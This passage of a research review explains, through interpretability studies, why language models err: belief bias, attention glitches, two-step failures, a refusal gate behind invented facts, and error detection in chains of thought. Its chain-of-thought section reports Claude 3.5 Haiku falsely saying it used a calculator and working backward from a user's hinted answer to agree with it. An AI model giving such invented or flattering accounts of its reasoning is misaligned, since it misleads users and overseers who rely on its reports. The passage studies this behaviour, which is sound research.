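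| Invalid, plausible | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Average | 81.6 | 94.6 | 86.5 | 96.7 |
| CE | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

Across all ten models, CE ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 when the models answered directly and from about zero to 0.147 when they wrote out their steps. A model that guessed at random would also score 0, so a low CE is a good result only if accuracy is high. A 2026 competition described in *FregeLogic at SemEval-2026 Task 11* therefore combined CE and accuracy in one score.

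### Validity and plausibility as directions

To see how a model represents its verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded its internal state at the last token before the answer. For each layer they computed

validity vector = average state before "valid" − average state before "invalid"

They grouped the states by the model's answers, whether or not these were right. They computed a plausibility vector the same way from a separate task, in which the model judged whether single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true.

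Adding the validity vector when the model was about to answer "invalid", or subtracting it when the model was about to answer "valid", flipped nearly every answer when done at some late layers but almost none at early layers. The plausibility vector was equally effective at flipping judgements of truth.

The two vectors also pointed in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the layers where steering worked well, the two vectors had an average similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two models in the table. As controls, the researchers made vectors for whether a request is harmless and for whether one term is a broader category than another. These control vectors had a similarity to the validity vector between −0.17 and 0.13.

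At a similarity of 0.6, the vectors are still about 53 degrees apart. A step of length 5 along the plausibility vector moves the state 3 units along the validity vector and 4 units at right angles to it. So the two directions overlap, but the model still distinguishes validity from plausibility to a considerable extent.

Some of the overlap may come from the method. If the four groups were equal in size, the accuracies in the table would mean that about two thirds of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with one third of those it called invalid. The difference between the averages for these two sets of arguments would therefore include some plausibility even if the model represented validity and plausibility at right angles. However, the similarity was about the same when models wrote out their steps and their answers hardly depended on plausibility,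 so this problem can't explain all of the overlap.

The answer words are another possible source. "Valid" and "true" are close in meaning in everyday English, and the network's state just before it answers must largely determine which word comes next. "Harmless" is also a positive word, but it doesn't express agreement with a claim. Using labels such as "X" and "Y" in both tasks would be a stricter control.

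### From overlap to bias

The plausibility vector also changed judgements of validity, as it should if the overlap matters, and the validity vector changed judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where each vector flipped more than three quarters of the answers in the other task. The exception was Qwen3-4B, where the figure was about half.

This is causal evidence that moving along the plausibility direction affects the verdict, but it adds less to the evidence from the similarity than it seems to. Subtracting the validity vector moves an average "valid" state to an average "invalid" one, and the boundary between them is probably about halfway. If the plausibility vector is equally long and the similarity is 0.6, subtracting it moves the state 60% of the way toward the "invalid" average, which is enough to cross the boundary. The similarity alone therefore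 predicts many of the flipped verdicts.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also checked whether models with more overlap were more biased. They used 57 combinations of model and prompt and fitted, in effect,

CE = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 if the model answers directly

with a small adjustment for each model. At a similarity of 0.6, this gives a CE of 0.26 for direct answers and 0.07 with written steps. The coefficient of 0.557 is statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 1.01, and the data come from only ten models. Since biased answers can increase the measured overlap, part of the relation may also be built in.

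Writing out the steps affects CE much more than the overlap does. Lowering CE by 0.188 through similarity alone would require reducing the similarity by 0.34, twice the whole range found in the two main models.

Chains of thought thus nearly remove the bias while leaving the two directions as closely aligned as before. Bertolazzi and colleagues do not explain why. The simplest explanation may be that written steps strengthen the logical signal. Suppose an invalid argument moves the state by −1 along the validity vector, and a plausible conclusion moves it by 2 along the plausibility vector. If the similarity between the vectors is 0.6, the conclusion adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the validity score. The total is 0.2, and the model wrongly answers "valid". If written steps strengthen the logical signal to −3 and the similarity stays at 0.6, the total is −1.8, and the model correctly answers "invalid".

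This explanation fits two other results. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' plots, many states lie near the boundary between answers when the model answers directly, but after written steps the states form tighter groups farther from it. And Lampinen and colleagues found little effect of content on easy inferences, where the logical signal should be strong. Another possibility is that the model takes the answer from the steps it has written, so plausibility hardly affects the state. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked only at the last token before the answer, so they can't tell how the verdict formed during the earlier steps.

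It is also unknown why the directions overlap. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. In most texts that contain logical arguments, the valid ones have true premises and therefore true conclusions, so a model is trained on few valid arguments with false premises. Those are the conflict inputs on which a shortcut based on truth would produce errors.

### Steering against the bias

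To reduce the bias, the researchers made a third vector by subtracting the average state in the plausibility task from the average state in the validity task. They multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at one layer while the model judged validity. They chose the layer by trying many and comparing the results.

The table shows how this affected direct answers. The first two columns are the published figures. The other two are accuracy plus or minus half of CE (in percentage points), assuming that the accuracies after steering are also averages over the four groups.

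| Model | Accuracy | CE | Agreement inputs | Conflict inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, before | 81.6% | 0.348 | 99.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, after | 82.2% | 0.072 | 85.8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 86.5% | 0.213 | 97.2% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 96.7% | 0.043 | 98.9% | 94.6% |

Qwen2.5-32B became much less biased but hardly more accurate, because its accuracy rose by about 14 points on conflict inputs and fell by about 13 points on agreement inputs.

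Qwen3-14B seems to have improved on both, but its accuracy after steering, 96.70%, is identical to the main text's figure for the same model with written steps. The appendix gives 98.47% for written steps. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error, and the tables alone don't show which, so the Qwen2.5-32B result is safer to rely on.

The vector may have lowered accuracy on agreement inputs without damaging Qwen2.5-32B's reasoning. Suppose its sound mechanism gets only 82% of arguments right, and plausibility had hidden the other errors on agreement inputs. Removing the shortcut would then bring accuracy on both kinds of input to about 82%, which is close to what happened. But general damage could also lower accuracy on agreement inputs. Syllogisms about made-up words would help distinguish these explanations, because plausibility can't affect the answers. If the model got about 82%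 of those right both with and without steering, the vector would have removed the bias without harming the model's reasoning.

This vector is the same for every argument. If the rest of the network only added up contributions to a score, the vector would shift every score by the same amount and leave the gap between plausible and implausible arguments unchanged. Since the gap does change, the vector must alter how later layers process the argument. It may act like a firmer instruction to judge validity rather than truth, which would reduce the model's use of plausibility without separating the two directions.

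Valentino and colleagues found that a fixed steering vector didn't correct every model (*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, AAAI 2026). Adjusting the steering to the input worked better in resistant models. This makes sense if steering directly shifts the verdict, because the shift must be towards "invalid" for a plausible invalid argument and towards "valid" for an implausible valid one.

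*Thinking in Schemas* (2026) separates logic from content in the text that the model writes. Its method, Boethius, has the model first work out the logical form of the premises and then apply it to the particular argument. This improved accuracy and reduced the content effect, both in large models that only received instructions and in smaller ones that had extra training. Like ordinary chain of thought, the method gives the model a better procedure to follow, so these results are weak evidence about how the model was organised beforehand.

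### Separate sources and a shared direction

A contaminated circuit and a shared direction are compatible explanations, because one model could have both. Some heads could carry logical information and others world knowledge, and their outputs could overlap along the direction that later layers use for the verdict. The additive toy network is arranged this way.

Overlapping vectors in late layers could therefore come from separate mechanisms, or from a single mechanism that estimates how acceptable an argument is from everything available, including its form and the truth of its conclusion. A single mechanism would resemble the one-system theory of human reasoning. Steering can't distinguish these possibilities, because suitable vectors can separate any two directions that aren't exactly parallel, whatever produced them.

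The two studies also differ too much to contradict each other directly. Kim and colleagues had a model with 345 million weights complete valid arguments and varied the truth of the premises, while Bertolazzi and colleagues had models at least ten times larger judge arguments and varied the truth of the conclusion. Nobody has shown that GPT-2 Medium has the shared direction or that Qwen2.5-32B has the suppression circuit.

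Tracing the overlap to its sources in one model would be more informative. Researchers could find the heads that write most strongly along the plausibility vector, remove them, and measure accuracy on all four groups of arguments and on syllogisms with made-up words. If the heads are a separate shortcut, CE should fall while accuracy on the made-up words stays the same. If that accuracy falls too, the heads probably also contribute to the logical reasoning.

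## Single mechanisms that sometimes fail

Belief bias shifts a model's verdicts in a predictable direction, so it makes sense to look for its source. Other errors have no obvious direction. A network may answer thousands of inputs correctly, fail on one, and then succeed on a similar-looking one. The same component may have produced both the correct answers and the error.

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studies this in one of the simplest tasks that need memory. The network reads a string of instructions, each followed by a bit (0 or 1). The instruction "w" (write) stores the bit after it, "i" (ignore) means the next bit has no effect, and after "r" (read) the network must output the stored bit. The right answer after "w 0 i 1 i 0 r" is 0. After "w 0 i 1 w 1 r" it is 1, because the second write replaced the first. The researchers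 call sets of such strings flip-flop languages, after the electronic circuit that stores a single bit.

### Errors on rare strings

The main network was a transformer with six layers and 19 million weights. It trained on strings of 512 symbols in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". Networks that had finished learning made no errors in 26,508 reads on new strings of the same kind.

The researchers then tested the networks on two kinds of string that were very rare in training. In sparse strings, 98% of the instructions were "ignore", so the last write was often far back. In dense strings, 10% were "ignore". On both kinds, the networks made occasional errors, which Liu and colleagues call attention glitches. The error rate differed widely between networks with the same design but different random starts. It also rose and fell within a single training run, even while the network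 stayed perfect on ordinary strings.

Liu and colleagues worked out on paper how a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each could solve the task. An LSTM, an older recurrent design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, made no errors in any of 100 runs. It had 133,000 weights and trained on a twentieth of the data.

The researchers trained more than 10,000 transformers to find a way to prevent these errors. Adding rare strings to the training data worked best, and 6 of 25 networks trained this way made no detectable errors. Several other changes helped without such data. Attention sharpening, a training penalty on heads that spread their attention over many tokens, cut errors about tenfold. Heavy embedding dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of the tokens' starting vectors during training, cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. Position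 encodings that stay fixed during training helped most on dense strings. The best networks trained without the rare strings combined several of these changes but still made some errors.

Language models showed a similar decline when Liu and colleagues turned the task into a story. Alice turns a light on or off, Bob eats a banana or an apple, and the model has to say whether the light is on. Every model they tested, the largest with 20 billion weights, did worse as the story got longer. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. The researchers suspect that glitches inside language models cause some of the errors where a model contradicts its prompt, but they didn't test this.

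### How one head can be right and then wrong

An attention head gives each token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It does this with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose that the right token scores 5 more than each of *n* distractors. Its weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n)

which is about 0.75 for 50 distractors and 0.23 for 500. If every ignored bit is the opposite of the stored one, the head favours the right bit by 0.75 to 0.25 in the first case and the wrong bit by 0.77 to 0.23 in the second. The head applies the same rule both times, and no other component has pushed towards the wrong answer.

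This dilution is unavoidable in ordinary attention if scores stay within fixed limits. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that every token's weight then shrinks towards zero as the number of tokens grows, and reports the same dilution in the heads of Gemma 2B, a language model. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) describes a related effect, in which a head's output varies less from one input to another as inputs get longer, so later layers receive less information about the input.

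But dilution alone can't explain many of the flip-flop errors. Liu and colleagues chose the ignored bits at random, so the distractors mostly cancel out. To cause an error, the wrong bits among 500 distractors would have to outnumber the right ones by more than 148, which practically never happens by chance. More plausibly, dilution shrinks the right answer's lead, so that a small disturbance elsewhere can reverse it. A head can also learn to discard what ignored tokens contribute. Then only the earlier writes compete with the latest one, and a dense string has about 115 writes, compared with about 26 in a training string.

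A head can also attend to the wrong token because of position. To find the *latest* write, the head must score tokens by both what they are and where they are. Suppose a write gets 5 points and every token gets 0.01 for each place further along the string. The later of two writes then correctly scores higher. But an ignored token 600 places after the last write gets 6 more points than the write for its position, so its total is higher by 1. Removing the position bonus would not fix this, because the head could then no longer tell the latest write from earlier ones.

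Liu and colleagues saw such a drift in a network with one layer and one head. On a string longer than any in its training data, the head attended to the latest write at first, but towards the end it attended only to recent tokens that held no information. They proved that a simplified network of this type can get strings of every length right only if one particular product of weights is exactly zero. Training on strings of limited length does little to push the product to that value.

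These one-head networks are the best evidence that a network can make errors without a bad component, since they have no second head that could cause the errors. The six-layer networks are weaker evidence because they have 48 heads with redundant and complicated attention patterns, and some of those heads could be competing.

Later research suggests that how a model encodes position matters more than dilution in this task. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on flip-flop strings of up to 64 symbols and tested them on longer sparse ones. With RoPE, a common method that encodes position by rotating vectors, accuracy was 97.2% at 256 symbols and zero at 1,024. With ALiBi, which subtracts a fixed penalty for each step of distance, accuracy was 99.7% at about 32,000 symbols. Replacing softmax with a function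 that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero didn't change the ALiBi result or prevent the failure with RoPE.

However, Vasylenko and colleagues report only the best of several runs, and Liu and colleagues had found no clear benefit from ALiBi on sparse strings. Dilution seems to matter in other tasks. When the network had to find the largest item in a list, accuracy with softmax fell from 99.2% for 16 items to 24.1% for 4,096. A version that can give items exactly zero weight and adjusts its sharpness to the list's length reached 62.7% on the longest lists.

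Two other papers propose changes to the same mechanism, neither of which removes a faulty part. *TRA* (2025) hypothesizes that information about meaning and information about position conflict in standard attention, so it drops low-scoring tokens before taking position into account. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) reports that rescaling the output of attention may offset the dilution.

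### Two-step questions that run out of layers

A network can also fail because it finishes one step too late to start the next. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono before it writes a word. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) tested six models with about 7 to 70 billion weights on such questions. They excluded questions that a model could answer with part of the wording missing, since those answers might come from a shortcut. They then examined the questions that a model got wrong even though it could supply each fact separately.

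To find out when each name appears, the researchers copied internal states into a second prompt that makes the model describe what each state represents. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate name (here, Lennon) first appeared around layer 8, at the word "Imagine". The final answer appeared around layer 17, at the end of the prompt. The second step therefore depends on facts that the later layers can supply. If the first step finishes late, the computation may already be past the layers that could have supplied the second fact.

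Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. They ran the prompt once, saved one token's state from a later layer, and inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer during a second run. This only gives the model more layers to work with, and it removes no component and adds no outside information. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

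The success rate is generous because it counts a question as repaired if any pair of layers works. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, some of which could succeed by luck, and nobody knows in advance which to use. The evidence on timing is mixed. The intermediate name appeared later in failures than in successes in only four of the six models, and by at most three layers (11.9 against 8.9 in LLaMA 3 8B). Running out of layers probably explains some of the failures, but extra processing could also help a right answer that a shortcut had narrowly outweighed.

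Longer chains don't fit the step-by-step account as well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions, the final answer could be read from Llama3-8B at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate name at layer 5.6. They found no reversal on two-step questions. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention picks out the answer, so a failure means the recall or the selection was too weak.

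Their counts also show that the models failed more often under greater load, when questions took more steps. Among questions where Llama3-8B knew every separate fact, it failed 41% of those with two steps and 59% of those with three or four. GPT-J failed 56% of those with two steps, 73% with three and 81% with four. But they also found that the early recall can act as a kind of intuition about the answer, especially in weaker models and on longer questions, which is closer to a second route than to a single mechanism.

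Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths even for a two-step question. When the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path goes through features for Texas and the other is a more direct shortcut. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, so the path through Texas affects the answer.

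### A refusal that known names switch off

The same study of Claude describes a mechanism that fails in a more predictable way. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same question about Michael Batkin, it replies that it has no record of him. The attribution graphs suggest that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in any conversation with a user. Features for unfamiliar names appear to strengthen this group, while features for known people and known answers appear to suppress it.

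Lindsey and colleagues tested this by intervening in the model. When they activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

This explains one kind of invented fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention. Activating the known-answer features made it invent a title.

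One gate can produce all of these results. Suppose, for example, that the default adds 4 to refusal and a familiar name subtracts 6 times its familiarity.

| Name | Familiarity | Refusal score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 0 | 4 | declines |
| Andrej Karpathy | 0.8 | −0.8 | invents a paper |
| Michael Jordan | 1 | −2 | answers correctly |

The familiarity values are illustrative. The gate works the same way in every row. It fails on Karpathy because it responds to whether the name is familiar, but answering the question requires knowing a particular fact about him.

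Lindsey and colleagues say they found only part of the mechanism. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. *PhantomBench* (2026) also reports that language models invent more about a concept the rarer it is in their training data, and that they treat made-up concepts much like rare ones. The gate alone would not produce this pattern, because if unfamiliarity always triggered a refusal, models would invent the least about made-up concepts. The default refusal may be weaker in other models, or weaker for technical terms than for people's names.

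### Telling a malfunction from a competitor

A hidden competing mechanism could produce many of the same failures as a single mechanism that sometimes fails. One way to tell them apart is to check whether errors are scattered or follow a pattern. The wrong answers in Liu and colleagues' study were spread over many distances between the write and the read, as one would expect if no single cue caused them.

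Retraining gives a stricter test. Suppose a network is trained twice, and each copy gets 1,000 of 100,000 inputs wrong. The copies should share about 10 errors if the errors are independent, and far more if a shortcut causes them. Some inputs are harder for any network, however, so the comparison should use inputs of similar length and difficulty. Scattered errors also don't prove there is a single mechanism, since many partial rules, like those Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic, would produce them too.

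*HalluSAE* (2026) found that some features of a sparse autoencoder were active mainly when a model substituted a wrong number, and others mainly when it replaced one person or thing with another. This could mean that particular components cause particular errors. But a feature might also be active because the model is handling a difficult number, in which case inhibiting the feature might make the answer worse.

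Errors that grow with input length suggest that a sound mechanism is weakening, but a competing shortcut may still decide the answer. Suppose the sound mechanism contributes 3 on short inputs and 1 on long ones, while the shortcut always contributes 2. On conflict inputs, the network is then right when they are short (3 to 2) and wrong when they are long (1 to 2). Agreement inputs reveal the shortcut because the two contributions add up, so the right answer leads by 3 even on long inputs. A single weakening mechanism should start to fail on long inputs of both kinds.

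Dilution complicates this test. Once a head spreads its attention, the bits it would otherwise ignore affect its output, so errors will be most common where those bits disagree with the stored bit. A researcher could easily mistake this for a shortcut that copies the most common bit. Shortening the string while keeping the same proportion of wrong bits would help distinguish the two. The diluted head should become more accurate, but a shortcut that depends on the proportion should affect the output as much as before.

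Ablation gives more direct evidence than strengthening a mechanism. If a separate shortcut causes the errors, removing it should correct them, as in the additive toy network. If one head produces both the errors and the right answers, removing it loses the right answers too, and only changing how the head works will help. Strengthening can't distinguish these cases, because sharper attention or extra layers could either make a single mechanism more reliable or help a sound one overcome a competitor.

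A failed search for a harmful component is weak evidence that none exists, because the researcher may have looked at the wrong kind of part, such as neurons in Liu and Lu's networks. A successful ablation can also mislead if the removed component only passed on information that later components used incorrectly. This was probably true of the first-layer error heads in long chains of steps.

### When a malfunction is a bias

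A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased, and one whose readings jump about is unreliable, but each has a single mechanism. Likewise, "bias" describes the pattern of a network's errors and doesn't imply that a separate component causes them. It seems reasonable to use the word when something irrelevant to the right answer predicts both when the network errs and in which direction.

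By that standard, some attention glitches are biases, though most are not. Liu and colleagues found that sharpened heads sometimes attended to an early write and ignored later ones. Such a head favours old information with high confidence, whatever the string contains. This happened more often with dense training strings than with sparse ones, so the training data affect whether a head develops this bias.

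Claude inventing a paper is a clearer case. A familiar name is an easy cue that the model knows the answer, and the cue is usually right, so relying on it is a shortcut. The conflict inputs are questions about obscure facts about famous people, which the model tends to answer even when it doesn't know. Deleting the known-name features wouldn't be a good fix, because the model needs them to answer the question about Jordan.

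Two-step failures are harder to classify. A shortage of layers makes long questions harder but does not favour any particular wrong answer, so it is better described as a limit than a bias. If the early recall in longer chains regularly favours one wrong answer, such as the fact most often mentioned with the person in the question, that part of the failure would be a bias.

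## Chains of thought with correct, invented and backward reasoning

A model that runs out of layers on a two-step question can often avoid the problem by writing down its first result. The written tokens re-enter the network at the first layer, so the second step also gets a full set of layers. This is one reason writing out a chain of thought helps with hard problems. Written steps also nearly removed belief bias in the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested. But a chain of thought is only more text from the same network, and it can describe a calculation the network never did.

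### Three ways to get a number

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning on three calculations with its attribution graphs. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that it computed the square root of 64, which is 8, so its text described the calculation correctly.

In the second, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one, and the graph contains no sign of a calculation. The researchers call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making up an answer without regard for the truth.

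The third prompt asked Claude to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. In the graph, features for 4 and 5 lead to features for dividing by 5, then to one for 4/5 = 0.8, and then to one for writing "8". Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the final answer 4. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.8.

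They tested the backward route by inhibiting its features one group at a time. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's answer away from 0.8. When they changed the number in the user's hint, Claude's steps on the cosine problem always ended at the new number. On the square root problem, Claude sometimes expressed doubts along the way but always ended with the right answer.

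The arithmetic in the backward route is correct, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. If the user had asked which cosine would give 4, the same route would have been correct. The process is unsound only because the prompt asked for the cosine and the model started from the user's answer. Deleting the division features would therefore harm other arithmetic and would not let Claude calculate the cosine.

The additive toy network doesn't fit the cosine problem, because Claude seems to have no sound method of computing the cosine that the hint could outweigh. Claude does have a sound method for the square root, and there the hint made no difference to the answer. Perhaps the model uses a hint only when it can't find the answer itself, but two problems are too few to tell. Multiplications that Claude gets right about half the time would be a better test, because a hint could override a calculation the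 model can do.

A reader of Anthropic's post about these results suggested that the backward chain is a special case of planning ahead, which Lindsey and colleagues had found in rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and Claude then wrote a second line that led up to "rabbit". Choosing the ending first works well for writing a couplet but is a bad way to check someone's arithmetic. It isn't known whether the two behaviours share components.

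The graph for the invented answer is weaker evidence than the other two, because the method could have missed a calculation. Claude might also make an informed guess without calculating anything. About 29% of random angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, while 6% have one between −0.1 and 0.1, so a model that had learned this pattern could favour certain digits.

Because attribution graphs hold attention fixed, they also can't show why the model attended to the hint, which may be the most important step in the backward case. If any step should be called biased, it is probably that one. Lindsey and colleagues chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, and they got satisfying graphs for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

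### Predicting errors from the shape of a graph

Reading graphs by hand is slow, and it depends on the reader's judgement. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether a program could recognise a wrong step from the structure of its graph alone. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), has four stages:

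1. Replace each feed-forward layer of Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, a stand-in made of features. (Ameisen and colleagues used a version that spans several layers.)
2. Build an attribution graph for each step in the written reasoning.
3. Keep the parts of the graph that account for a set share of the influence, such as 80%, and summarise them in a list of numbers. Some numbers describe the whole graph, such as how many features are active and how uncertain the output is. Others describe the strength and influence of the features, or how densely they connect.
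4. Train a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

The classifier's input doesn't include what any feature represents. It might record that 300 features are active and loosely connected, but not that one of them relates to multiplication.

The researchers used three sets of problems: Boolean expressions (such as "True and not False"), arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. A program generated and checked the first two sets. A larger Llama model judged the reasoning steps for GSM8K, and the researchers reviewed a substantial part of its labels by hand.

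They compared CRV with ten other methods, which used the model's output probabilities or simpler measurements of its internal state. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50%. The last column shows the share of correct steps that CRV flags as wrong when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the errors.

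| Problems | Best other method | CRV | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 58.8% | 75.9% | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 37.1% |
| Word problems | 62.6% | 70.2% | 79.6% |

CRV does best on every task, but it would be a poor error detector in practice. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong. Among 100,000 such steps, a threshold that caught 190 of the 200 errors would also flag about 79,000 correct steps. CRV also takes too much computation, so Zhao and colleagues don't propose it as a practical checker.

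They then tested each classifier on the tasks it had not trained on. The table shows AUROC.

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| Word problems | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |

The pattern that marks errors in one task does not reliably predict errors in another. Between Boolean expressions and word problems, the scores fell below 50%, so the pattern was slightly more typical of correct steps in the other task. A classifier trained on all three tasks did nearly as well as classifiers trained on a single task for arithmetic and word problems, but not for Boolean expressions.

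### Whether an error signature means an error mechanism

CRV could be detecting either a separate mechanism that produces errors or the ordinary mechanism malfunctioning. A malfunction can look different from normal operation without involving any extra part.

Zhao and colleagues plotted the graph statistics for all the steps in two dimensions, and the wrong steps fell within part of the region covered by correct ones. They conclude that many errors are near misses, structurally similar to valid steps. This is weak evidence that errors come from a disturbance in the same mechanism that produces correct steps. A single harmful head would hardly change the number of active features or the density of the graph, so its errors would also look like near misses.

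The poor transfer between tasks counts against one general error mechanism, although each task could still have its own.

The signature might also reflect difficulty. Multiplying 7 by 14 is harder than adding 5 and 9, and the harder step might produce a more diffuse graph whether or not the model gets it right. CRV still outperformed the other methods when the researchers tested expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately, but that controls for problem length, not the difficulty of each step. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same step would be more informative. The signature does seem to reflect more than uncertainty about the next word, since AUROC on arithmetic fell only from 92.5% to 89.6% without the whole-graph statistics, which include that uncertainty.

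Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to repair two errors. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found that 5 + 9 is 14, but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98 and 98 + 7 = 105. CRV flagged the second step, and the researchers traced the problem to an unusually active feature in the last layer that was strongly associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and ran the model again from that point, it correctly wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147.

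The corrected solution still needs multiplication one line later, so this doesn't simply remove a shortcut. The feature was active too early, and its graph doesn't establish why. As in the backward cosine example, the calculations in the wrong solution were all correct, and the error was in when the model did them.

The repair is also limited evidence because the feature is in the last layer, where it acts almost directly on the next word. The wrong step began with "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add". Forbidding the word "Multiply" at that point might have worked just as well.

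The researchers fixed the first error by weakening a feature and the second by strengthening one that had been too weak. These repairs fit a common mechanism with wrongly set strengths better than they fit a component that only causes errors, though two hand-picked cases can't settle the matter.

### Shortcuts when the goal is far away

A model may also change how it reasons within one chain of thought. In *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) studied this in four models from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

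In one of their problems, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 4 more than Walter. The question is how many Judy has. The shortest solution goes from Peggy (5) to Walter (7) to Judy (11). A model could also work out that Judy's mother has 2 apples, which is true but doesn't help answer the question. The shortcut is to choose that fact because it contains Judy's name, which is also in the question.

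The researchers first added one irrelevant fact to GSM8K problems. GPT-4 used the fact in 21.1% of problems when it had no special appeal and in 35.5% when it shared a name with the question. For PaLM 2, the figures were 18.4% and 57.9%. On artificial problems with four steps, GPT-4 almost never used either kind of fact, and GPT-3.5 used facts that shared a name with the question slightly less often than the others.

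To see when in a chain this happens, they wrote five-step problems and supplied the correct steps up to some point. They then compared how often the model chose the useful next fact with how often it chose an equally plausible distractor. The further the model was from the answer, the more often it chose the distractor. This trend was clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4.

A sound choice requires working back from the question. Judy's number depends on Walter's, and Walter's depends on Peggy's, so Walter is the next useful person after Peggy. A model with limited capacity may fail to trace this chain when more steps remain. But that failure alone would make it choose each fact half the time. When many steps remained, the models typically chose the distractor more than half the time, so something must have biased them towards it.

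The simplest explanation is that the shortcut has about the same strength throughout, while the sound search gets stronger as the goal gets nearer. The network doesn't change, but each written step shortens the remaining search and makes the next choice easier. However, Aoki and colleagues looked only at what the models wrote, and a single mechanism that scores facts by several cues at once could behave the same way.

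### First guesses that cause rechecking

Newer reasoning models write much longer chains and often recheck their work, sometimes after they already have the right answer. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that an early guess causes much of this. They studied DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from R1.

To measure the guess, they made a model answer each question 64 times without reasoning and compared these answers with the one it gave after reasoning. The guesses were often wrong. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, R1 got 76.7% right after reasoning, but its most common guess was right for only 3.3%.

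The researchers then split the questions in half by how far the guesses were from the final answer. In the half with the larger conflict, the reasoning was 21% to 43% longer across three models and three tests. On the tasks they examined closely, the models first reached an answer at about the same point whether the conflict was large or small, and the extra text came afterwards. This makes it less likely that the questions with larger conflict were simply harder, leading to both worse guesses and longer reasoning.

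The researchers tested the cause in two ways, both with the 14-billion-weight model. First, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached an answer. On AIME 2024, the model normally wrote an average of 10,796 tokens, 5,773 of them after its first answer. Deleting the question removed 3,090 of those later tokens, or 54%. On the other tests, the cut was between 31% and 36%. Accuracy rose from 19 to 20 out of 30 on AIME 2024 and from 11 to 14 on AIME 2025, largely because the model no longer got stuck repeating the same text.

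Deleting the question also removes information that a useful check would need, so shorter chains alone don't show that a guess was responsible. The comparison between the two halves is better evidence, because deletion had the most effect where the guess conflicted with the reasoning. It reduced the difference in length from 43% to 13% on AIME 2024, and from 32% to 15% on a letter-counting task.

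In the second test, they trained the model on the guess, using 50 versions of a statement about the number of letters in a particular word, and then had it count those letters. They trained the comparison models on statements about other words.

| Statements about the word | Average length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 455 tokens | 83.4% |
| Comparison for wrong | 356 tokens | 89.5% |
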